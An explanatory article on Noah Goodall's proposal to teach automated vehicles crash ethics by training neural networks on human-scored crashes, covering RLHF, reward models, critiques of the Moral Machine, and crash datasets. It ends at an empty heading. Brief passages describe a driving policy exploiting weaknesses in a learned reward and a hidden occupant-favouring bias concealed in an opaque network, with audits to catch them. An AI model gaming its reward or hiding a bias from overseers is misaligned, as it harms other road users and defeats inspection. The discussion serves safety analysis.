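# Teaching autonomous vehicles ethics from simulated and recorded crashes scored by people

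## How a crash becomes a training example

Much of the engineering behind automated vehicles aims to prevent collisions. A smaller body of research concerns what the driving software should do when it can no longer prevent one and every remaining path puts somebody at risk. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Center for Transportation Innovation and Research, suggested training a neural network to make this choice. A neural network is a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match its examples. People would score how ethical each possible action was in simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes (events in which only a rapid evasive manoeuvre prevented a collision). The network would then learn from these scored examples.

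Goodall had already presented the plan at a workshop in July 2013, in a poster titled *Ethical Decision Making in Automated Vehicles During Unavoidable Crashes*. Both versions describe it as theoretical. The scores would serve as the network's standard of right and wrong, so the main question is whether human scores are reliable and unbiased enough to train on.

### Why a perfect vehicle can still crash

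The roboticists Fraichard and Asama named the problem in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A machine is in an inevitable collision state when it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it follows from there. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on motion planning, gives the simple example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. Even if its brakes and steering work perfectly, the vehicle will reach the wall in less than a tenth of a second. At low speeds, the set of these states is hardly bigger than the obstacle itself, but it becomes much larger as the speed rises.

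A competent vehicle would not drive at a wall like that. Other road users are harder to avoid because software can only estimate where they will go, so Bautin, Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard restated the concept in terms of probability in a 2010 paper also called *Inevitable Collision States*. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gives stopping times from 100 km/h of three seconds for a passenger car and eight for a loaded tractor-trailer, and nobody can forecast the surrounding traffic that far ahead. The software also cannot treat every apparent threat as real. Some drivers approach a stopped queue at speed and pull into a turning lane at the last moment, which looks just like the start of a rear-end crash, and a vehicle that took evasive action each time would create other dangers. Even a road without human drivers would have animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Wildlife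 alone accounted for 256,000 crashes in the United States in 2000.

In another of Goodall's cases, the vehicle is waiting at a traffic signal, boxed in by queued vehicles, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Better sensors would detect the truck sooner, but the vehicle would still have nowhere to go.

A human driver improvises in the seconds before a crash, while an automated vehicle follows logic that, as Goodall points out, programmers may have written months or years earlier. This is largely true of trained systems too. A policy, the learned function that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does, normally gets its weights before release. The software works out the particular manoeuvre in the moment, but using a standard set before the crash. One advantage is that people can spend an hour thinking about a choice that the vehicle will have to make in a fraction of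 a second.

### The bus on the bridge

Goodall works through one such choice, which he adapted from the writer Gary Marcus. An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus suddenly veers into its lane. Three paths are open:

- Veer left and off the bridge. This guarantees a severe crash, but one that involves no other vehicle.
- Hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate crash for both vehicles.
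- Try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane there is no crash, but it has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If it does not, the two vehicles collide with only part of their fronts overlapping, and that kind of crash carries a greater risk of injury than a full frontal one.

To compare the paths, software needs a number for each. Goodall offers what he calls a primitive form of the calculation:

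f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X), summed over every outcome x in X

X stands for a path and the set of outcomes it could lead to, and x stands for one of those outcomes. The severity of the outcome is s(x), and its probability if the vehicle takes that path is P(x | X). The expected severity of the path, f(X), is the sum of each outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. The software chooses the path with the lowest expected severity.

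Goodall regards the range of outcomes and their probabilities as the most technically complex part of the formula, and severity as the most morally difficult, because s has to place death, injury and property damage on a single scale. A table with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on that scale. In this example, leaving the bridge and hitting the bus each have one certain outcome. Squeezing past has an 80% chance of a severe crash and a 20% chance of no crash, which has a severity of zero. In the first row, harm to people in the bus accounts for 20 of the 50 points for the head-on crash and 35 of the 90 for the severe one.

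| How someone judges severity (all figures invented) | Off the bridge | Head-on | Squeezing past | Lowest f(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every injury counts the same, whoever suffers it | 60 | 50 | 0.8 × 90 = 72 | Head-on |
| Injuries on the bus count double | 60 | 70 | 0.8 × 125 = 100 | Off the bridge |
| A severe crash is hardly worse than a moderate one | 55 | 50 | 0.8 × 55 = 44 | Squeezing past |

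The vehicle acts differently in each of the three rows even though the probabilities are identical, so whoever fills in the severities has made the moral choice. The formula also involves assumptions, because it adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable and has no term for who caused the danger. It also has no separate term for how confident the software is in its estimates, although Goodall says path planning would have to take that into account.

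### Goodall's three phases

Phase 1 relies on written rules that developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists would agree on openly. The rules would follow principles that most people accept: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users should get priority. A safety metric would decide between options that the rules rank equally, such as two paths that lead to similar injuries. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, the vehicle would brake and evade.

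Phase 2 adds the neural network and keeps the rules as its boundaries, so the network would concentrate on scenarios that the rules do not cover. The bridge example could include one such scenario, because a rule that injury is better than death does not settle whether a moderate crash that is certain to happen is better or worse than a one-in-five chance of avoiding a crash altogether.

Goodall proposes that people "score potential actions and results as more or less ethical", without the time limit of a real crash. These raters would judge how ethical possible actions were after the event, not predict what most drivers would do or report what they would have done themselves. Goodall's description of the phase does not specify a scale, the number of raters, how to choose them or how to handle disagreements. It also groups actions with results, although the two may deserve different scores.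 For example, squeezing past the bus might be reckless but happen to cause no harm. Anyone who builds the scoring form has to decide whether raters should score the action or the result.

In Phase 3, engineers would extract symbolic rules from the trained network and translate them into natural language, so that people could find out why a vehicle behaved as it did in a crash and correct that behavior. Goodall noted that rule extraction was still a research topic and that the rules do not capture every decision accurately.

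### Judging an action and copying a driver

A label is the answer that goes with a training example. Phase 2 depends on judgement labels, which are raters' scores or choices about which action was better. Most driving data contains behaviour labels, which record what a driver did, as an example to copy. If a camera filmed a human driver who met the bus on the bridge, swerved right and clipped it, the behaviour label would be "steer right". Raters with time to study the film might decide that the head-on crash would have been better, and the judgement label would then favour the opposite action.

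Behaviour labels are easy to collect because every logged trip produces them. Goodall mentions ALVINN, an early Carnegie Mellon project in which a small neural network learned to steer after watching a human driver for just two minutes. But a log contains only one trajectory per scene. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* that it has no quality labels for the driver's other feasible actions. They add scored alternatives to the training data, though the scores measure driving quality.

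Fitting a model to moral judgements also has precedents. Goodall describes the Metric of Evil, a model built with US Army funding to compare the morality of two battlefield actions by adding up the evil of each action's consequences. A panel of experts rated a set of test cases, and the developers adjusted the weight of each type of consequence until the model's output matched the panel's ratings. In the terms of the bus example, they learned s from raters.

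Methods described as learning from human feedback or preferences do not always use judgement labels. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewards a planner for staying close to a recorded trajectory in the desired style, which makes the recording a behaviour label. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains on preferences among candidate trajectories, but those preferences are based on rewards calculated by an offline evaluator. Neither paper's reward comes from a person comparing different responses to a crash and judging which is better.

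### The training sequence

The modern way to carry out phase 2 would be reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the policy then trains to get a high predicted reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the approach up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using Atari games and simulated robots. ChatGPT later made it widely known, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tried it on 200 crash scenarios in *The Ethical Decision Head*. Applying it to a crash takes seven steps.

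Choosing a scene means choosing both an event and the moment at which the scene starts. If it starts too early, the vehicle can simply brake, and if it starts too late, every path leads to the same outcome. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) gives a method for finding when a collision in recorded driving became unavoidable. It keeps the other vehicles on the paths they actually took and calculates whether any combination of steering and braking, within the grip of the tyres, would have avoided the collision. This calculation relies on hindsight, because the analyst knows where the other vehicles went, while the vehicle in the scene has only an estimate.

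**Generate candidate actions.** A planner proposes several candidate trajectories, or paths the vehicle could take from that moment. Goodall's phase 1 rules could be used at this step to remove any path they forbid. The planner also limits which preferences raters can express, because they can only judge the paths they are shown.

**Predict the outcomes.** A recording shows only the outcome of the path the driver took. A simulator has to predict the outcomes of the other paths and their probabilities, which are the P in Goodall's formula. Any error in these predictions becomes part of the scene that the raters judge.

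Raters can score each candidate action, as Goodall imagined, or compare two actions and say which is better. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons, which they found easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. Their raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and typically answered within three to five seconds, much faster than the unhurried scoring Goodall had in mind. Raters could also call two clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them, and the researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the database. That is sensible for a video game, but in a moral dilemma "I cannot compare these" may be a rater's considered answer, and a crash dataset built the same way would lose it.

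**Fit the reward model.** The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns the results of paired contests into ratings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two actions, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the head-on crash at 1.2 and squeezing past at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.449, and 1/1.449 is about 0.69, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the head-on crash about 69% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability of a win.

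Training reverses this calculation, using the raters' known choices to find the unknown scores. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose the head-on crash and 1.17 if the rater chose to squeeze past. The training algorithm changes the model's weights to minimise the total penalty. The resulting scores can also be used to predict choices between crashes that nobody has compared. If leaving the bridge scores −0.5, the model predicts that 85% of judgements will favour the head-on crash over it.

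The formula uses only the difference between scores, so 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 69%, and an action can score higher than the alternative without being acceptable. A single scale of scores also cannot represent raters who prefer the first path to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are single numbers.

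The 69% is also ambiguous. It could mean that 69 raters out of 100 firmly prefer the head-on crash and 31 firmly reject it, or that every rater is wavering. The reward model gets the same score either way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements people make under particular instructions, in a cultural context and sometimes under time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that 10% of answers are random. With that adjustment, the 69% falls to about 67%, and no prediction can exceed 95%, however large the gap in scores.

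During training, the policy acts in simulated scenes, the reward model scores its actions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions with higher scores. Most of this happens without people. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. They kept sending new behaviour to the raters during training, and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", so engineers commonly limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. In a crash simulator, the danger would be that the policy learns an odd manoeuvre that scores well only because no rater has seen anything like it.

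The reward model and the policy need separate tests, both on scenes that were not used in training. The reward model should predict raters' choices in those scenes. Christiano and colleagues held back a fraction of 1/e, or about 37%, of their comparisons to check each of their reward predictors. People have to judge the policy's choices, because the policy was trained to score well on the reward model and a high score from that model would prove little. The test scenes must also differ substantially from the training scenes. A good result on the same bridge with a slightly faster bus is little evidence of a good result when a child runs out between parked cars.

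## Arguments for and against learning ethics from scored crashes

A reward model that passes its tests can predict which action raters would prefer in a new scene, but whether a vehicle should take that action is a separate question. Goodall made his proposal partly because he concluded that the two approaches engineers would naturally try first, written rules and harm minimisation, would each sometimes produce behaviour that many people would reject.

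### Why rules and harm minimisation fall short

Goodall tests the idea of written rules with science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, the law would forbid a vehicle to brake hard to avoid a collision, because sudden braking can give the occupants whiplash. It might even forbid the vehicle to leave the driveway, since entering traffic always carries some risk. Developers could keep adding exceptions, but freak accidents and new road designs would keep producing cases that no rule covers. Somebody would also need the authority to settle each case, such as whether it matters in the bridge example if the bus is empty or has three passengers, or if those passengers are children.

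Traffic law also has gaps because it relies on the driver's discretion. British law requires due care and reasonable consideration for others, as Reed, Leiman and colleagues point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021). A vehicle driving at the speed limit in bad weather may still fall short of that standard. Human drivers also sometimes pass a red light to make way for an ambulance, although the rules require them to stop.

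Harm minimisation always gives an answer, but the answer can be disturbing. Suppose a vehicle has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and the collision would kill a rider with a helmet 30% of the time and a rider without one 50% of the time (invented figures). If nothing else differs, the vehicle will always hit the helmeted rider because the expected severity is lower. By the same logic, it would hit the car with the better safety rating or, if developers measured damage in dollars, the cheaper car. Goodall considers this unfair because it targets people who paid for safety rather than those who did not. According to crash statistics he cites, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man when two drivers of similar age collide, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A vehicle that estimated age and sex from camera images could therefore reduce expected deaths by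 steering towards young men.

A developer could make the formula ignore helmets. But Goodall's phase 1 rules give priority to vulnerable road users, and that priority also depends on how badly a collision would hurt each person. The developer would need a principle that explains why a cyclist's fragility should count and a missing helmet should not. Most people would have a view on both cases long before they could state such a principle.

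### Judging cases before stating principles

Goodall compares ethics with computer translation. For years experts wrote translation rules, but programs that learned from examples did much better. He expects learning methods to help wherever people cannot put the rules they follow into words.

Moral philosophy gives this idea some support. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) discusses two cases from Philippa Foot. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workmen and kill one on another track. In the other, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Both choices kill one person to save five, yet most people accept the driver's and condemn the surgeon's. Philosophers still disagree about why. In 1985, Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a bystander who diverts the trolley, but she abandoned that judgement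 in 2008 (Hölzer, 2025, *Enter Technico*). Her change of mind is a reason to give raters time, but also a reason not to treat even their slowest scores as final.

Goodall also argued that the network should learn from people's ratings of crashes rather than from what drivers did in them. A driver might push a nearby vehicle into oncoming traffic to avoid a collision. A network trained to copy that action would learn self-preservation, although the same driver might later condemn the manoeuvre. Goodall wanted the network to learn how people believe they ought to behave, and raters who aren't trying to escape a crash are better placed to judge that.

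Raters need more than time to judge well. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted moral judgements to come from people who are impartial, know the relevant facts, understand the interests at stake and try to overcome their prejudices. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, concede that few survey respondents would come close to that standard. They also point out that people who favour cars that save the most lives would rather buy one that protects its passengers. Raters who imagine themselves in the vehicle may likewise let self-preservation influence their scores.

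In 2014 the case for scoring rested almost entirely on reasoning, with little evidence. Goodall cited a neural network that had classified hypothetical decisions as moral or amoral, but only in a simple case. He also cited Bill Hibbard's proposal to derive moral weights by polling people about many hypothetical situations.

Goodall's phase 2 combines learning from the scores with explicit principles. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote on machine morality, had distinguished top-down methods, which start from explicit principles, from bottom-up methods, which learn from examples or experience. They found limits in both and recommended combining them. Goodall borrows their comparison with bringing up a child, in which parents enforce boundaries while the child is still learning to think about right and wrong.

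### Approval is not the same as rightness

Even unanimous raters could be wrong. *A Category Mistake* (Blog of the APA, 2022) applies David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" to the Moral Machine, an online survey that collected some 40 million choices between crash outcomes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) argues that researchers misuse thought experiments when they use them to validate decision-making algorithms. On this view, matching raters on every test scene would not show that a reward model's judgments are ethically correct.

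Etienne (2020), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, attacks the use of the Moral Machine to set standards and the approach behind it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page lists a 2018 paper on a voting-based system for ethical decisions among the project's publications, so his concern applies to existing research. Rigley (2022), in a summary of the paper under the same title, reports Etienne's complaint that the respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave first reactions without reasoning about them. According to Rigley, Etienne also argues that people do not normally settle such matters by vote, and that responsibility breaks down when a machine that is not a moral agent makes the choice. Rigley finds the distinction between describing morality and prescribing it compelling, but is less convinced by Etienne's opposition to autonomous vehicles as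 a whole.

Goodall's unhurried scoring partly addresses the objection about first reactions but not the one about voting, because a reward model fitted to many raters' comparisons tends to give the higher score to whatever the majority chose. Savulescu and colleagues consider this dangerous because many people would probably prefer to save members of their own ethnic group, and because belief in the subordinate role of women was once almost universal. A network trained on scores from that period would have learned that prejudice.

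Leaving the public out has problems too. Ethical theories disagree about the trolley. Utilitarians, who seek the greatest total well-being, require the driver to divert it, some philosophers who put duties first forbid this, and strict egalitarians might toss a coin. The theories also depend partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, which Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few". People can also refuse to use a machine if they disapprove of its ethics, as Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan note in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*.

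Savulescu and colleagues therefore propose a procedure that uses both public judgements and ethical theories. Researchers first discard judgements that change with wording or mood, and check that respondents understood the facts, had time to think and represent the population. Citizens' juries can discuss the remaining judgements. Policymakers, working with ethicists, lawyers and other experts, then compare each judgement with several ethical theories, giving more weight to those that more theories support. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019), in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, had already set a similar condition for letting preferences influence vehicle design.

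The procedure gives clear results in some cases. Utilitarianism supports the public preference for saving more lives, as does contractualism, which is based on what people would choose if they did not know who in the crash they would be. The public preference for saving women over men fails because neither theory supports it, nor does Kantian ethics, which requires equal respect for every person. Age is harder because utilitarians would favour the young and Kantians would forbid the distinction. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book Hölzer reviews, would use human rights to break the tie, so the ban on discrimination would rule out age as a criterion. Hölzer replies that this may only repeat an ethical argument already considered, and that a tie-breaker can exclude options without identifying the best one.

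Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no set way to handle popular judgements that some theories support and others reject. A later restatement, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, acknowledges that it is still unclear when theory should give way to intuition and when intuition should give way to theory. *Digitising reflective equilibrium* finds little evidence that theorists ever carry out the underlying method, reflective equilibrium, thoroughly.

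The procedure also fits training poorly, because it produces policies, while a reward model may need scores for thousands of scenes, and no panel could deliberate about each. A panel could instead decide which facts about the people in a scene raters may see, reject scores that depend on forbidden facts, and check the trained network's choices. Savulescu and colleagues call for this last step, an ethical audit. The objection therefore defeats any claim that a vehicle acts rightly because raters approved. The scores can still serve as evidence if somebody examines them before developers train on them.

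### Are crash dilemmas realistic?

Many people in the industry reject the subject. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), former Waymo director David Twohig argues that a self-driving car should never have to choose who lives and who dies because its designers built it never to react too late, and Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes the premise. Good design can remove many of the vehicle's own mistakes, but it cannot stop the distracted truck driver in Goodall's traffic-signal case.

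Keeling reports a more careful version of the argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A vehicle moving fast enough to be trapped in a dilemma will probably lack the control to choose, and if it were slow enough to make a meaningful choice, it probably wouldn't be in a dilemma. How often real crashes leave any choice is an empirical matter. Keeling grants Himmelreich's point for the sake of argument and says that imaginary dilemmas would still be useful, just as the ideal gas law helps explain real gases although no ideal gas exists.

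Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle could brake and let the rider hit the crowd, or accelerate into the rider, killing one person and saving the rest. If harm were all that mattered, the vehicle would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks that braking is permissible, which suggests that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. Raters could express that difference in their scores, whereas a formula that only adds up injuries leaves it out. But a preference for braking could also be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from not acting. Savulescu and colleagues similarly suggest that the public preference for letting a vehicle stay on course may only be attachment to the status quo.

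Uncertainty is a more serious difficulty. In a standard dilemma everyone knows what each action will do, but for a vehicle, questions such as whether it can stop in time are most of the problem. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) treats setting such questions aside as a strength of the thought experiment, because it considers them distractions. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* describes driving as a series of decisions in a changing environment, and Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whom Keeling quotes, hold that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes.

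Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk, which weights the moral value of each outcome by its probability, as Goodall's formula for the bus on the bridge does with severity. Dilemmas whose outcomes are certain provide no information about the probabilities, but they help people work out the values. Keeling argues that people must decide what is valuable before they can calculate an expected value.

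He concedes, though, that dilemmas do not work as direct inputs to an algorithm that controls how a vehicle crashes, partly because such algorithms need explicit rules and partly because the vehicle will not know each person's chance of survival. Goodall's network needs no explicit rules, so only the second reason applies to it. If raters score scenes in which exactly two people will certainly die, the network learns to depend on facts that no sensor can supply. Recorded and simulated crashes avoid this problem only if developers give the network the vehicle's uncertain estimates and show them to the raters too.

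By 2016 Goodall himself was arguing for a move from trolley problems to risk management, which applies an expected-severity calculation to all driving, not just to crashes. For example, a vehicle might have to decide whether to change lanes when it estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Goodall suggested that the severity values could reflect society's preferences, which leaves a role for raters. But he also saw an advantage over machine learning, because investigators could retrace the calculation after a crash.

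One of his examples shows how much a crash dataset would miss. A vehicle in the middle lane, between a large truck and a small car, moves slightly towards the car because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have consulted either group. A rater watching a single pass would see nothing wrong. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) similarly criticises working out what one driver should do and then making the answer a rule for every vehicle. The method is still usable with realistic cases, but raters then need to judge uncertain scenes, ordinary manoeuvres and the effect of a choice when a whole fleet repeats it.

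### Hidden self-protection

Manufacturers have an incentive to favor occupants, who are their customers. Goodall asks who would buy a car that might risk the buyer's own family to protect a stranger, and warns that a company could build extra protection for occupants into a complicated neural network. Nobody could find this bias by reading the network's weights, and it would show up only in long-term crash trends.

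Opacity also matters in court, where an injured person may have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. Reed and colleagues point out that a system trained on examples cannot justify its actions. Goodall notes that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky recommend decision trees, whose steps people can follow, but he regards a decision tree as another set of rules, with the weaknesses of rules. He proposes keeping the openly agreed phase 1 rules as fixed limits.

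Real regulations show what such limits might look like. According to Hölzer, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows a vehicle to swerve away from an imminent crash under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the vehicle's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to slow down unmanageably.

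Under these conditions, the vehicle on the bridge would probably brake without having to learn from scored crashes. Driving off the edge is more dangerous for the occupants than braking and colliding with the bus, and squeezing past would probably end in a collision. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral candidate, wants braking to be the default in every crash until vehicles can predict the effects of swerving well enough.

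Limits this strict leave a network very little to decide. Loosening them gives it more to decide but also leaves more room for a hidden preference. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving appears to allow more trade-offs. It gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. If two paths both complied with that law and carried the same total risk, a network could always choose the one slightly safer for its occupants without breaking a rule.

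Fixed limits also cannot correct detection failures. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. A rule against considering age fixes neither problem. Hölzer warns that unequal treatment can stay hidden unless testers break down the results by characteristics such as size or skin tone.

An audit could test directly whether the network favours its own occupant. Testers could simulate a crash between two identical cars with one occupant each, and run it twice, with the network driving a different car each time. If the network shifts risk to the other car both times, it is favouring its own occupant. The audit would detect this only in the kinds of scenes that testers thought to include.

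Goodall did not recommend using learned ethics without human-designed rules until it had been tested further. This position is reasonable because a network's opacity rules out using it alone, while limits and audits make a restricted network easier to defend. However, the restricted network would still operate in cases where the rules give no answer, and the rules offer the least protection in those cases.

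### Too narrow a set of crashes

Goodall warns that a network with a narrow training set can learn morals that nobody intended, "similar to an extremist". This can happen even if the raters don't hold extreme views. If the training set had 50 scored scenes involving cyclists, and the cyclist had just run a red light in nearly all of them, raters might reasonably give priority to the other people. The network could then learn either that fault matters or that cyclists matter less, because both lessons fit the scores. The difference would appear only when the vehicle met a cyclist who had done nothing wrong, so test scenes from the same collection would not reveal it.

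Reed and colleagues doubt that developers can collect enough cases, because crashes are rare and no training set can cover every possibility. They add that a vehicle trained on cases does not learn the principles behind them, so it has no principles to apply in a new situation. Simulation can supply missing scenes, such as those with law-abiding cyclists, but someone first has to notice they are missing. Fixed rules would block some of the worst results.

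In phase 2, the network would replace the earlier fallback of braking and evading. Developers could keep that fallback for scenes unlike any that raters have scored, but they would need a reliable way to recognise those scenes. Without one, the narrow data limits the method to situations that closely resemble the training set.

Reed and colleagues prefer what they call ethical goal functions, which state explicitly what the vehicle should aim for. Government bodies would define these functions with input from citizens and stakeholders. If raters' scores helped set the weights in such a function, biased examples could still give cyclists too low a weight. But an inspector could see that weight and challenge it before the vehicle went on the road.

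## What recorded and simulated crashes can teach

Raters need crashes to score, whether their scores train a network or set the weights in an explicit goal function. Recordings of real driving show real roads, speeds and mistakes, but they contain far fewer moral choices than one would expect from their size.

### What the instrumented cars caught

Most crash databases start from police reports. One of the best known, the General Estimates System, is a nationally representative sample of police-reported crashes in the United States. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, note that such reports rely on site visits, interviews and reconstruction after the event. Police may attribute a rear-end collision to following too closely and miss the driver's fatigue or the blind corner that hid the queue, and their reports do not include near-crashes.

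Instrumented cars record the seconds before a crash. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC with five video channels, radar and motion sensors, and followed each for 12 to 13 months. In *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, Neale, Dingus and colleagues report that the study covered 241 drivers and about two million miles, and collected almost 43,000 hours of data. The team recruited extra drivers under 25 and people with high mileage to capture more crashes. The drivers soon seemed to forget the cameras, which filmed them driving while tired or impaired and breaking traffic laws.

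The study captured 82 crashes, 761 near-crashes and 8,295 incidents (conflicts that call for a milder evasive manoeuvre). According to Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005), the police recorded only 15 of the crashes. The table covers the 69 crashes with complete data.

| Type of conflict (selected) | Crashes | Near-crashes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
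| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 191 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 5,783 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 766 |
| Oncoming traffic | 0 | 27 | 184 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 6 | 108 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 16 |

More than half of the 69 crashes were tyre strikes or other light contacts, and only five involved an airbag deployment or an injury in a police report. No instrumented car hit a pedestrian or a cyclist, so raters asked to weigh a pedestrian's safety against an occupant's would have only six near-crashes to judge. The sample also included little rural driving. Virginia Tech (2005) lists among its limitations that nobody in the sample was aged 16 to 17 or over 75.

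The successor study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), was much larger. It monitored about 3,400 drivers at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. An introduction to the study titled *Overview* puts the total at about 35 million vehicle miles and more than a million hours of video. Hankey and colleagues count 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. The public database gives a severity for 1,541 of the crashes:

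- 112 were severe, with an airbag deployment, an injury, a rollover or a violent impact.
- 159 were less severe but probably serious enough to report to the police.
- 633 involved contact with an object or a departure from the road, with little or no damage.
- 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn.

That leaves 271 events that most people would call crashes, or roughly one for every 130,000 miles. Few of these are likely to have given the driver a choice between harming different people. A training set of thousands of moral choices would therefore require far more driving than SHRP 2 recorded, or a way to build new scenes from the crashes and near-crashes already recorded.

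Many of the drivers also made no real decision. In the 100-Car study, inattention contributed to 78% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes, counting glances at mirrors and blind spots as well as phones and fatigue. If a driver looks down and runs into the car ahead, the behaviour label is "carried straight on", even though the driver never considered the alternatives. A network trained to copy that label would treat the lapse as a choice to stay in lane.

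### How researchers find the dangerous seconds

Nobody can watch a million hours of video, so the SHRP 2 team ran algorithms called triggers over more than 5.5 million trip files. Each trigger looked for a pattern in the sensor data that often accompanies a crash or near-crash:

| Trigger | Threshold | Flagged events that video confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration of at least 0.65 g | 22% |
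| Braking on a freeway | Deceleration of at least 0.3 g | 8% |
| Sideways acceleration | At least 0.75 g for 0.2 seconds | 2% |
| Sudden steering | Sideways acceleration changing by more than 1 g per second for 0.8 seconds | 1% |

The best trigger, a deceleration of 0.65 g (a loss of about 23 km/h every second), was still wrong nearly four times out of five, and the confirmed events include conflicts less urgent than a near-crash. Other triggers used signals such as anti-lock brakes activating. Drivers could also press a button to report something unusual, and 15% of those presses led to a confirmed event, sometimes one the driver had only witnessed.

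The triggers detect what the instrumented car did, so they are good at finding drivers who braked hard but poor at finding drivers who did nothing. Hankey and colleagues give the example of another vehicle almost hitting the side of the participant's car. If the participant never reacts, the button may be the only evidence of the near-crash. The team also reviewed the most violent events first, and expects that many near-crashes remain undiscovered. A training set drawn from this database would contain too many scenes in which somebody braked and too few in which the driver did nothing, which would make it harder to check raters for omission bias.

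Sensor data also cannot show what a driver intended. In a "flying pass", a driver closes fast on a slower or stopped vehicle and swings around it at the last moment. The speeds, distances and steering can look the same as in a narrow escape, although the driver planned it. SHRP 2 therefore counts an event as a near-crash only if the manoeuvre was not premeditated, and staff checked every candidate event on video. One of the four cameras filmed the driver's face, which may show surprise. Reviewers in the 100-Car study also relied partly on subjective assessment, alongside sensor data, to separate near-crashes from incidents, so both datasets included human judgement before any rater was asked about ethics.

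Even factual descriptions were sometimes uncertain. Trained SHRP 2 coders recorded 75 variables for each crash or near-crash, including fault, the event that set it off and the driver's evasive manoeuvre. In periodic tests, their answers matched those of experts 88% of the time on average, but only 70% to 80% of the time for the evasive manoeuvre. A behaviour label has to record that manoeuvre, so a developer who took labels from the coded database would start with a noticeable error rate. Measuring steering and braking directly would avoid some of these errors, but it would not show what the driver was trying to do.

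### Simulating what the driver did not do

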